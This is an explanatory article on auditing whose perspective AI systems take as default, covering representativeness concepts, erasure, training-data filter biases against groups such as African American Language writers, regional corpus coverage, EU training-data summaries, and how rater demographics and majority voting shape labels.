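# Perspective audits of AI systems: whose viewpoint a model takes as its default, and how to find the groups it leaves out

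## What a default is and what it means to leave a group out

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions from people in most of the world, often without being told where the person lives. The answer to "When does the tax year end?" depends on the country. In Britain it ends on 5 April, according to the government's *Income Tax rates and allowances for current and previous tax years* (2026). In the United States, the IRS allows either the calendar year, which ends on 31 December, or a fiscal year that ends at the close of another month. In Australia it ends on 30 June, according to the government portal myGov's *Tax time* page. In India it begins on 1 April, according to the Income Tax Department's *Definition of "tax year"*, and so ends on 31 March. A model that replies with a single date has assumed a country, whether or not the reply names it.

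A perspective audit is a structured check of whose experiences and views an AI system treats as typical, and whose it leaves out. The name is a convenient label for several separate practices, and there is no settled standard for what an audit must include. An auditor can review the training text and the people who label data and build the system, compare the system's answers with opinion surveys, and study its replies to prompts that name no group. An auditor can also test performance for each group, look for excluded groups that nobody thought to list, and trace a skew to the stage of development that produced it.

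### Defaults and steered responses

A model's *default* is what it says or assumes when the prompt names no group, place or viewpoint. A *steered response* is what it says when the prompt specifies one, as in "When does the tax year end in Australia?" Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the example of an assistant that recommends a recipe with animal products, then switches to a vegan one after learning that the user is vegan. They do not object to a narrow default as a fallback, so long as the user can override it.

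A model may lean heavily toward one perspective when nobody specifies one and still adopt any other on request. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) uses the tax-year question to introduce LocQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers depend on place. The paper describes this difference in terms of knowledge. A model may have learned the Indonesian drinking age in training and still give the American one to a person who asks in Indonesian. Most earlier tests named the country in the prompt, so they measured what the model knew about that country but not which country it would assume if none were named.

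The difference matters to users because steering takes work. If the default is American, an American gets the right date without naming a country, but an Australian has to know to name theirs. A model can also ask which country the person means, or list several. That is often the better reply, but a list still puts some countries first and leaves most of them out.

### The people who shape a default

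A model can come to take the United States as its default without anyone deciding that it should. The assumption can build up over several stages of development, each involving different people.

Development starts with a *base model*, which a company trains only to predict text in a large collection of documents. If most English-language pages about tax concern American tax, the model's most likely completion of "the tax year ends on" will be an American date. Most of the people who wrote those pages were not thinking about AI systems, and people who publish little online have little influence on the model. Engineers also use *quality filters*, which are programs meant to select web pages that are good enough to train on, so whoever designs a filter influences whose writing is included.

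*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers supply example answers, and raters (people or other AI models) compare answers and mark the better one. The developers choose the raters, write their instructions, and decide how hard to push the model toward the answers the raters prefer.

How hard developers push a model toward high-scoring answers has a large effect, which Dierking and colleagues explain with the standard formula for this kind of training. At the theoretical optimum, the trained model gives an answer with probability proportional to *p* × exp(*βr*), where *p* is the answer's probability under the base model, *r* is its score, or reward, and *β* is a number that grows as developers loosen the tie to the base model. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 55 of 100 raters prefer answer A. Under the usual method for turning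 votes into rewards, the gap between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. With *β* at 1, the trained model gives answer A 55% of the time, which matches the raters. With *β* at 10 it gives A 88% of the time, and with *β* at 20, 98%, so a slight majority among raters becomes a nearly universal default. Real post-training mixes many goals, so the exact percentages mean little, but the effect runs in the same direction whether or not anyone intends it.

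A company that builds a product on a model usually puts its own text, a *system prompt*, ahead of the user's message, where the user does not see it. An Australian bank might write there that all its customers live in Australia. If a customer then asks when the tax year ends, the reply "30 June" looks like the model's default, but it is a response steered by the bank's instructions. An auditor who can reach the model only through the bank's website cannot easily tell whether a reply is a default or a steered response.

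### Senses of "representative"

People who object to a default often say that the data or staff behind it were not representative, but that word has several meanings. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted out its uses in four papers published in 1979 and 1980. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) extend that work to AI. Sometimes the word is only praise, given without a reason. The following senses have more content.

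- **Miniature.** The sample has the same proportions as the population. If 9% of the population run a business, so do 9% of the sample.
- **Coverage.** The sample includes the population's full range, with at least one member of every relevant group. The proportions need not match.
- **Absence of selection.** Nothing about the way people entered the sample favoured one sort of person over another. This is a claim about the procedure, and a fair lottery meets it whatever the draw turns out to be.
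- **Typicality.** One case, or a few, can stand for the whole.

The American magazine *Literary Digest*'s poll on the 1936 presidential election is a standard example of selection bias. The magazine took most of its ten million names from telephone directories and car registrations, at a time when many poorer voters had neither a telephone nor a car. Only 24% of the people who received a ballot returned it, and, as Matthew Salganik explains in *Bit by Bit* (2018), supporters of the Republican Alf Landon were more likely to do so. The magazine predicted that Landon would win, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide.

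Typicality is the sense closest to a default, which lets one sort of person stand in for everybody. Chasalow and Levy show how typicality can exclude people, using *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Robert and Helen Lynd. The Lynds wanted a town "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but they also wanted one with few Black and foreign-born residents, which they conceded was unusual. Muncie had a growing Black population, whom the Lynds left out of their results. One table reports how many schoolchildren agreed that the white race was the best on earth, with a note that the figures include no answers from Black pupils. Many newspapers and readers took the book as a picture of the whole country.

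An invented example shows how a dataset can satisfy one sense and fail another. A tax office wants to test a chatbot on questions from 300 taxpayers. In its country, 90% of taxpayers are employees, 9% run a business and 1% live abroad. A miniature would contain 270 employees, 27 business owners and three people abroad, and three people are too few to show how well the chatbot serves that group. A random draw, free of any selection, would include nobody from abroad about one time in twenty. For coverage, the office might take 100 people from each group. It might then find that the chatbot answers correctly for 95% of employees, 80% of business owners and 50% of people abroad. The plain average of this sample is 75%, but the true figure for the country's taxpayers is 93%. The office can recover the true figure by weighting each group by its share of the population, if it knows those shares.

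Dataset builders seem to favour coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. They found that 66 used the coverage sense of "representative" and 15 used the miniature sense, while ten claimed to be representative without justification. A paper could use more than one sense. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend that authors state which sense they mean and why.

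### When leaving something out is erasure

Every answer leaves out nearly everything, so omission alone is not a fault. Researchers call harmful omission *erasure*, but they have defined it either very broadly, for instance as a lack of adequate representation, or for one narrow setting, such as image labelling. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition meant to work across systems that process language. Under this definition, erasure occurs when an output that ought to reflect certain knowledge gives some target less emphasis than it would get in an alternative output that did less to repeat a harmful pattern.

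That gives six components, and an auditor has to fill in every one. Their worked example is a program that summarizes news. Given an article about a police shooting, it writes a summary that includes the words "He then died in an officer-involved shooting."

| Component | What the auditor specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the system may be erasing | The role of police officers in the death |
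| Object of analysis | Where the auditor looks for it | The summary |
| Background conditions | The social or historical pattern that the output should not repeat | News coverage that plays down police use of deadly force |
| Base knowledge | The information that the output should reflect | The contents of the original article |
| Alternative | A better output, which repeats the pattern less | "Police officers shot and killed him" |
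| De-emphasis | How the output gives the target less weight than the alternative does | The wording hides who fired |

Specifying the base knowledge keeps the charge of erasure fair. If the article never mentioned who fired, the summarizer could not have reported it, and the auditor should examine the article instead. The moral judgment depends mostly on the background conditions, which separate erasure from ordinary shortening. People will disagree about these conditions, and an auditor who sees no harmful pattern in crime reporting will see no erasure in the summary either. The definition cannot settle that dispute, but it requires both sides to write down their assumptions. Researchers often skip this step. Liu and colleagues reviewed nine papers on erasure by language systems and found that the papers rarely spelled out a better alternative, so readers usually had to infer it from the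 measurements.

The target doesn't have to be the group that is harmed. In the example, the target is a fact about the police, but the people harmed are those the police shoot and their communities.

Applying the same components to the tax-year question shows that a default is not automatically an erasure. The reply "31 December" is the object of analysis, taxpayers outside the United States are the target, and the published tax law of various countries is the base knowledge. An alternative reply could say in one sentence that the date depends on the country and give a few examples. The original reply de-emphasizes taxpayers elsewhere by omitting the fact that other dates exist. To call this an erasure, one must also argue that treating American arrangements as the world's normal ones is a harmful pattern and that this reply repeats it. Many people would accept that argument if the question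 came from Sydney, but few would if it came from Ohio.

### Omission and simplification

A model's answers can leave a group out altogether or present it only as a caricature. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) calls these *omission* and *simplification*, and reports a study of each, using models from 2024 or earlier.

To look for omission, researchers collected 280 replies to prompts of the form "I like art. Which city should I visit?", covering seven interests. Southern European cities came up in 49% of the replies. Eight of the world's sub-regions never came up: Central, Western and Eastern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia and Micronesia. How bad this is depends on what alternative one has in mind and which population one thinks travel advice should reflect. Micronesia has few cities to recommend, but that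 doesn't explain the omission of Western Africa, which has Lagos, or Central Africa, which has Kinshasa.

To test for simplification, the researchers had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and paid raters to mark the themes in each. The raters found economic themes in 20% of the descriptions of African cities, a higher share than for any other continent. They found cultural themes (such as museums, architecture and language) in 21%, a lower share than for Europe, North America or Latin America. The two themes were about equally common in the African descriptions, so the skew shows only in comparison with other places. The travel replies had a similar flaw. Southern Asia appeared in them but was well represented only when the user had asked about spiritual experiences.

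An auditor can find omissions by counting names, but to find simplifications, the auditor has to read what the model wrote about the people it did mention. A developer could make a travel assistant include one African city in every list, and the descriptions of that city could still be as thin as before.

### Why exclusion is often silent

An average score can hide failures in a small group. The tax office's chatbot was right for 93% of the country's taxpayers. If it began failing every taxpayer living abroad, that figure would fall by only half a percentage point. A manager who watched the overall score would probably attribute the drop to noise.

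The tests used to evaluate a model may leave out the same groups the model does. AI researchers compare models on shared sets of test questions, called benchmarks. Chasalow and Levy point out that when a benchmark does not reflect the people who will use a system, it rewards models that do well on the wrong population. A model's scores can then rise for years while the model gets no better for anyone the benchmark left out.

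Complaints are a poor substitute for testing, because they come from people who use the system and notice the fault. Someone who gave up on a chatbot after a few useless replies does not complain, and neither does someone who never had access to it. A newcomer to Sydney who is wrongly told that the tax year ends on 31 December may believe it. The *Literary Digest* received more than two million ballots, but it could not tell from them who had not sent one.

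Sometimes the data that would expose the gap does not exist. Chasalow and Levy describe Mimi Onuoha's "Library of Missing Datasets", a catalogue of information that nobody has collected in fields otherwise full of data, such as statistics on police brutality. According to Onuoha, these gaps are not accidental, because the institutions with the power to collect the figures may have little wish to see them.

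## Reviewing the training text: who wrote it and whose writing was filtered out

A base model gets its first assumptions from its training text, which usually comes mostly from web pages. In a composition review, an auditor estimates whose writing that text contains and whose writing the developers removed while preparing it.

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, and discard most of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) applied a standard set of filters to a sample of Common Crawl, and only 13% of the text remained. Much of what developers discard is boilerplate, stray code or pornography, but some of it is ordinary writing that scores badly.

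### Counting a group before and after filtering

A composition review has five steps.

1. Choose an attribute, such as where writers live, what they do for a living or which variety of English they use.
2. Find a proxy for it. Web pages rarely come with facts about their authors, so the auditor needs an observable sign that stands in for the attribute, such as an address ending in .uk or a sentence that begins "I am a nurse".
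3. Count the pages, words or websites that carry the sign. The choice of unit matters, because one large news site can hold more pages than thousands of personal sites.
4. Divide the group's share of the corpus by its share of a reference population, meaning the people against whom the auditor compares the corpus. The result is the *representation ratio*. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares match, and 0.5 means that the group has half the text its numbers would suggest.
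5. Repeat the count after each filter.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much of a country's web text comes from rural people, who make up 20% of its adults (an invented figure).

| Stage | All pages | Rural pages | Rural share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original crawl | 1,000,000 | 120,000 | 12% | 0.6 |
| After a word blocklist | 900,000 | 108,000 | 12% | 0.6 |
| After a quality filter | 300,000 | 24,000 | 8% | 0.4 |

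The blocklist removed a tenth of all pages and a tenth of rural pages, so the ratio did not change. The quality filter kept 33% of the remaining pages but only 22% of the rural ones, which cut the ratio by a third. In general, a filter that keeps a fraction *g* of a group's pages and a fraction *a* of all pages multiplies the group's ratio by *g*/*a*. This factor does not depend on the reference population, so an auditor can measure a filter's effect on a group without first deciding which population the corpus should resemble.

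Most of the shortfall in this example existed before filtering. Rural people had a ratio of 0.6 in the original crawl because they published less, so a developer who dropped both filters would still have that gap.

The ratio measures whether a group's share of the corpus matches its share of the population, not whether the corpus covers the group well enough for a model to learn about it. The 24,000 rural pages might be enough for a model to learn a good deal about rural life, but the model might still default to an urban setting when a prompt doesn't mention a place.

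### What quality filters reward

OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3, its 2020 model, to distinguish random Common Crawl pages from a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, Wikipedia articles and books. The more a new page resembled the text in that set, the more likely it was to enter the training data. OpenAI called such text "high-quality" in its paper but didn't say precisely what that meant.

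In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suited the test well because they are all roughly the same kind of writing, and a school's location links its paper to census data on the people who live nearby.

The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. The score is the estimated probability, from 0 to 100%, that a text belongs in the high-quality pile. Across 968 schools, each of the following went with a rise of about one percentage point:

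- a doubling of local home values
- a quadrupling of the number of students
- a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree
- a 14-point rise in the urban share of the county's population

These effects are modest, but they add up when a school is small, poor and rural. The full set of school and neighbourhood traits explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points. A filter like this can put a group at a disadvantage if its members tend to write about lower-scoring subjects or in a more personal way, even if it detects nothing about the members themselves.

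The filter's scores don't match other standards of quality, which weakens the defence that it removes bad writing, whoever produced it. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored worse than prizewinning nonfiction, and worse than amateur fan fiction. The filter mostly measures how closely a text resembles the writing it was trained to favour, and that writing comes from a narrow range of sources. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common were large British and American news outlets.

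*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) looked for similar effects on a far larger scale than the school newspaper study. The researchers found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, on which the owners describe themselves, and took one other page at random from each site. They used software to identify the site's topic and location from the "about" page and, where the owner was an individual, the owner's occupation or other role. They then ran six quality filters and four language detectors from real training pipelines on the sampled pages. Developers use the language detectors to pick out pages in English.

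One of the quality filters is a set of simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher model. The rules remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, too full of symbols or short of common English words. They removed about 28% of pages overall, but the rate varied widely:

| Grouping | Lowest removal rate | Highest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the site | Law, 19% | Women's fashion, 47% |
| Role of the owner | Counsellors, 16% | Jewellery designers, 42% |
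| Region | Northern Europe, 26% | Eastern Asia, 31% |

The gap between regions is small compared with the gaps between topics and roles. Many of the low-scoring pages listed product names or specifications, and their original content was probably pictures. A text-only corpus underrepresents people who communicate mainly through images, even if nobody is biased against their topics, such as jewellery.

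For filters that score each page, Lucy and colleagues simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. A classifier built like GPT-3's removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, which would cut their share of the corpus by about a quarter. Another classifier, trained on Reddit-linked pages, put 43% of game developers' pages in the top tenth.

The evidence that this reflects a bias toward high-status people is mixed. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. Organizations scored lower than individuals, although the researchers had expected them to score higher because they can pay for editing.

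The language detectors produced a clearer geographical pattern. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were in English but contained names of people, products and places that the software mistook for another language. Others were bilingual, such as pages with an English text and its Chinese translation. For all four detectors, Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. An "English" corpus may therefore exclude an Asian business that publishes in English for international readers because its pages also include text for readers in its own region.

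Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone, but developers combine several, so the total losses could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest. The evidence is also getting old. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relies on the 2022 and 2024 studies in its review of the social effects of quality filters. Since those studies, developers have begun using language models to rate pages, and those ratings may favor different qualities.

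### Blocklists and African American Language

A blocklist is cruder than a classifier because it ignores context. To build C4, a corpus released in 2019, Google removed every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Under this rule, a page of sex education and a page of pornography can be removed for the same word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) showed that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. The researchers also released a version of C4 without the blocklist applied, so anyone can compare the corpus before and after that step.

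In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) compared C4 with and without its blocklist to see how filtering affected African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They used a classifier to find pages in which AAL was the most likely variety. The blocklist removed about 8% of all pages (from about 395 million to 365 million) and 37% of AAL pages (from 447,032 to 280,604), cutting AAL's share of the corpus by about a third.

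That share was only 0.11% to begin with. Across 12 open corpora, AAL's share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%, except in one collection restricted to educational pages, where it was 0.0009%. These shares are difficult to convert into representation ratios because not all Black Americans speak AAL, those who do often write mainstream English online, and the corpora include English from many countries. But the shares are so small that the ratio would be far below 1 on any plausible count of speakers.

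Deas and colleagues also used 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality to score pages in AAL and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the AAL pages. Length may explain part of this, because the AAL pages were about a third shorter on average, and quality filters tend to give longer texts higher scores. Most of the filters also scored transcripts of natural AAL conversation above tweets and hip hop lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so using filters that remove less AAL would not be enough to put much everyday AAL into a corpus.

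Filters can also remove writing about a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl and examined 72,659 that at least one filter had flagged. Within this set, C4's blocklist flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people. It flagged 61% of those that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men.

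The researchers calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the 61% figure is not the share of all sentences about women that the blocklist removes. The pattern also differed between filters, so how much text about a group is lost depends heavily on which filter the developer chooses. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. C4's blocklist flagged 99% of the sentences about Central Americans, while a toxicity classifier flagged 8% of them.

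Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This suggests that the filters remove a lot of text needlessly, but the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary web text could be quite different.

Developers know about some of these mistakes. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that commonly used lists of banned websites wrongly included popular blogging platforms, where many people without their own site publish. Strict filtering may also be unnecessary. In small-scale experiments, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found training "surprisingly resilient" to text that standard filters would have removed. If that also holds for large commercial models, developers could loosen the filters that most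 exclude some groups, with little harm to the model.

### Sorting 30.9 billion pages by region

An auditor can also start with a finished corpus, rather than a group or a filter, and check which parts of the world it covers. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) does this for FineWeb, a large open corpus of English web pages, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages, which together hold 30.9 billion documents. Both corpora had already been filtered, so the results don't show what was removed.

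The researchers inferred a region from each page's web address, without reading the page. Their program tries several signs in order and stops at the first that works:

1. an explicit setting in the address, such as "country=ca" for Canada
2. a match in a table of 1.3 million known sites and parts of sites, such as the "/uk" section of a multinational company's website
3. a country code elsewhere in the address
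4. a national ending such as .de or .fr, but not endings such as .io, .tv and .ai, which sites all over the world use

The researchers built the table from Common Crawl records going back to 2008. Each record counted as a weighted vote for a country, based on the page's address and language settings. An entry is high-confidence only if it has at least 20 weighted votes, at least 90% of them agree, and it appears in three or more crawls.

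The team sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of 5,954 *locales* to see what the pages were about. A locale is a language paired with a place where people use it, such as French in Haiti. Software grouped each sample into topics and assigned every topic to one of 14 cultural categories, including knowledge, dialects, and norms and morals. The team also sorted 277 benchmarks about particular cultures into the same categories and regions. An auditor can then find the categories in each region that have text but no benchmark, as well as those with a benchmark but very little text.

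Crossing the 14 categories with 19 world regions gives 266 combinations. All 266 had at least 50 documents, but 56 (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean lacked one for 11 of the 14 categories, Central America for 10, Central Asia for 7 and Central Africa for 6.

Fifty documents is a very low threshold in a corpus of 30.9 billion, so reaching it shows only minimal coverage. The amount of text varied more than a hundredfold between regions. Regional figures also hide gaps in individual languages. Chichewa in Malawi had only 546 documents, too few to reach the threshold in any category, and no benchmarks. Bosnian in Bosnia had 3 million documents but no benchmark aimed at the region. In the Caribbean, the main languages other than English supplied only about 5% of the documents, so the region's apparent coverage came largely from English pages.

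Sorting text by language alone would miss cultural differences between places that share a language. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of cultural categories in pages from such places, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely different. English pages from India and the United States were 0.071 apart, and Arabic pages from Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart. These differences are small but well above random variation, since random halves of one locale's documents were almost always less than 0.002 apart.

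An earlier version of the study used all the non-English pages but only about a fiftieth of the English ones, and the entire Caribbean seemed to have neither text nor benchmarks. The missing text appeared in the full corpus. An auditor who works from a sample should therefore check how it was drawn before concluding that a region is absent.

### Where the labels fail

The program could not assign a region to 74% of the documents, so a country's share of the labelled documents may be far from its share of the corpus. Suppose 5% of the labelled documents come from one country. Its true share of the corpus could be anywhere from 1.3%, if none of the unlabelled documents came from there, to 75.3%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the labels alone are not enough to narrow the range.

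The unlabelled pages almost certainly do not resemble the labelled ones, though the usual shortcut is to assume that they do. The largest locale in FineWeb-CLaR is British English, with 1.33 billion documents. In AboutMe, which located websites by what their owners wrote, the United States came first and Britain second. The difference is probably because British sites often end in .uk, while American ones mostly end in .com, which doesn't identify a country. A representation ratio based on the FineWeb-CLaR labels would therefore understate the presence of Americans, the group auditors most often suspect of being the default.

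Lucy and colleagues used websites' self-descriptions to place 63% of their sites in a country, compared with 10% using national web endings. But their method needs an "about" page and was built for English, so it also leaves out much of the web.

Even the labels that FineWeb-CLaR did assign often conflicted with other evidence. Al Ghussin and colleagues tested samples of 1,000 web addresses at each confidence level. Only 41% of the high-confidence labels matched the country declared in the page's code, and 22% matched the country where its server was. Some of these mismatches occur because "region" can mean different things. An Egyptian recipe site may run on a French server, for example, and both countries are correct. The writer's own location or background matters most for a perspective audit, but none of these signals records it directly.

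The labels for cultural categories are even less reliable. Two people sorted 100 topics by hand and agreed on a category for 85 of them, and the software's final category matched theirs for only 22% of those 85. The researchers treat this part as exploratory. They also reshuffled the labels at random to mimic that error rate, and all 266 combinations of category and region still had enough documents every time. The broad finding about coverage is therefore fairly safe, but a more specific claim, such as how much Kenyan text concerns morals, would not be.

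Counting pages also does not show how many people wrote them. In 34% of the locales, a single web domain supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 locales, one domain supplied all of them, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated text. A language can therefore appear on the web even if none of its speakers wrote the pages. The same problem affects more carefully built data. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked safety datasets one language at a time and traced some text described as written by native speakers to machine translation from English.

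A page about a group, or in its style, may also come from somebody else. Deas and colleagues had three native AAL speakers read texts that the classifier had picked out of C4. The readers judged 51% of the texts that contained features of AAL unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person, and others were marketing posts from company accounts, including one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the AAL pages in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are authentic but not how people ordinarily talk.

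The classifier was not more accurate when it was more confident. The readers found AAL features in 45% of the texts it gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the errors were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The true amount of AAL by AAL speakers is therefore probably well below the already tiny counts, and a developer who tried to fix the shortage by collecting more pages the classifier scores highly could end up with more advertising and lists.

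### What an outsider can check

All of these studies used open corpora or filters described in enough detail to copy. The leading laboratories do not publish their training text, so an outside auditor cannot count anything in it directly.

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is free and open-source. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

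The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists better diversity checks among its purposes, and some of the information it requires in a summary would help with a composition review. Companies must describe the languages in their data. If they collected web pages themselves, they must also describe the pages' geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

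The template stops well short of what a representation ratio needs, however:

- It does not ask for the exact mix of sources. A company reports the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).
- It asks for regional or demographic traits of the training data as a whole only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give.
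- It covers the data after processing, so there is no earlier count to compare. Companies must describe how they removed illegal content, but the template excludes the choices they make to improve a model's abilities, which is where quality filters belong.
- A company that used a ready-made public dataset, such as a Common Crawl snapshot, can name and link to it without listing its domains.

Even if a company followed these rules fully, readers might still not be able to tell whether its filters had removed half of a region's pages.

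The domain list is still useful because an auditor can sort it by country and type of site, and see which national newspapers, forums or government portals appear on it. A site missing from the list may still have supplied training text, because it could fall outside the top 10% or have arrived through a public dataset. The list also does not show how much text each site supplied.

An auditor who has the filter, or a good description of it, can test it without the corpus by collecting comparable texts of known origin and seeing which ones score badly, as Gururangan and colleagues did with school newspapers. If the filter is secret, the auditor can test public filters and open corpora of the same general kind, some of which were designed to imitate commercial ones. The results show what such methods tend to do, but applying them to a particular company's model requires a further assumption.

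Companies could supply the missing figures without releasing any text. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a filter's word list also publish how often the filter flags content about different groups. A laboratory could do the same for its whole pipeline. It could run a public proxy on its corpus before and after each filter, then publish the counts and the share of pages the proxy could not label.

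## Reviewing the people who label the data and build the system

Even a filtered corpus contains the writing of millions of people. Post-training depends on far fewer people, and the developer chooses them. In 2022 Anthropic released a dataset of 169,352 comparisons between answers for training helpful and harmless assistants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made all the comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

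A review of the people behind a system covers its raters, who judge answers, and its developers, who design the system, decide when to release it and hire the raters. An auditor can look for the raters' influence in the data because they make thousands of small judgements, but developers make a few large decisions, many of which leave no written record.

### How ratings become a training signal

The developer collects raters' choices between candidate answers and trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. During post-training, the reward model scores new answers, and the assistant shifts toward giving the kinds of answers that score well. Raters also label single texts as, for example, "unsafe" or "hate speech", and developers use those labels to train filters and grade finished models.

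Raters often disagree about the same item, and developers usually combine their judgements into one label by majority vote. This works well if there is one right answer and raters differ only through independent mistakes, which rarely outnumber correct judgements, but it works badly if the minority has a reason to object.

Suppose ten raters judge an assistant's joke about a regional accent. The three who grew up with that accent object, and the other seven find the joke acceptable. A majority vote produces the label "acceptable", the same label the joke would get if all ten had liked it. If the raters split the same way over 100 such jokes, the dataset will label all 100 acceptable and contain no record of the objections.

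Most projects pay for fewer than ten raters per item. If the developer draws three of these ten at random, there is a 29% chance that the panel includes nobody with the accent and a 53% chance that it includes one, who is outvoted. The objectors have a majority in only the remaining 18% of draws. The label depends mostly on the makeup of the panel and partly on luck.

A stored tally ("70% acceptable") shows how many raters objected but not which ones. To discover that everyone with the accent objected and nobody else did, an auditor needs an identifier for each rater, linked to some facts about them. Many datasets lack this. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare the judgements of different groups of raters but had to leave out HelpSteer2, a well-known dataset, because it came with averaged scores and no identifiers.

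### Whether the raters' backgrounds show in the labels

Many developers have recruited raters through online marketplaces. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, one of the most popular, 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India, according to a 2018 report cited in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025). Three research projects from 2023 and 2024 tested whether such imbalances matter.

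For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues took 300 items from Social Chemistry, a dataset about which everyday acts are acceptable, and 300 from Dynahate, a dataset of hate speech. On a research website, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries rated these items. For each demographic group, the researchers averaged the members' ratings of each item and calculated the correlation between those averages and the dataset's original labels. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

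| Raters | Match with Social Chemistry | Match with Dynahate |
|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in an English-speaking country | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Lived longest in an African or Islamic country | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Lived longest in Latin America | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Native English speakers | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Other native languages | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| White | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.56 |

These gaps probably overstate the differences in opinion. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 of the Social Chemistry ratings, about 28 per item, while Latin Americans supplied 281, fewer than one per item. An average of 28 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, and less noisy numbers generally correlate better with other measures, so some of the gap would appear even if the two groups held the same opinions.

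Santy and colleagues also concluded that datasets tend to match the views of people similar to their original labellers. Social Chemistry's labellers were largely college-educated white American women, and new raters from similar backgrounds matched its labels well. The pattern did not hold for age. Most of the original labellers were in their thirties, but new raters of that age matched the labels less closely (0.66) than those in their twenties (0.74) or fifties (0.69).

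The *DICES Dataset*, by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), avoids the problem of having too few ratings from each group because every rater judged every item. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by age and ethnic group, to judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They then removed 19 raters for careless work, such as answering very fast or giving every conversation the same label.

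A safety expert had also labelled each conversation. The expert's label differed from the majority vote of the remaining 104 raters in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and the reverse happened in only 4%. About a third of the raters' individual ratings were "unsafe", so they had not missed the danger altogether, but a majority vote labels a conversation safe if only a third of its raters call it unsafe.

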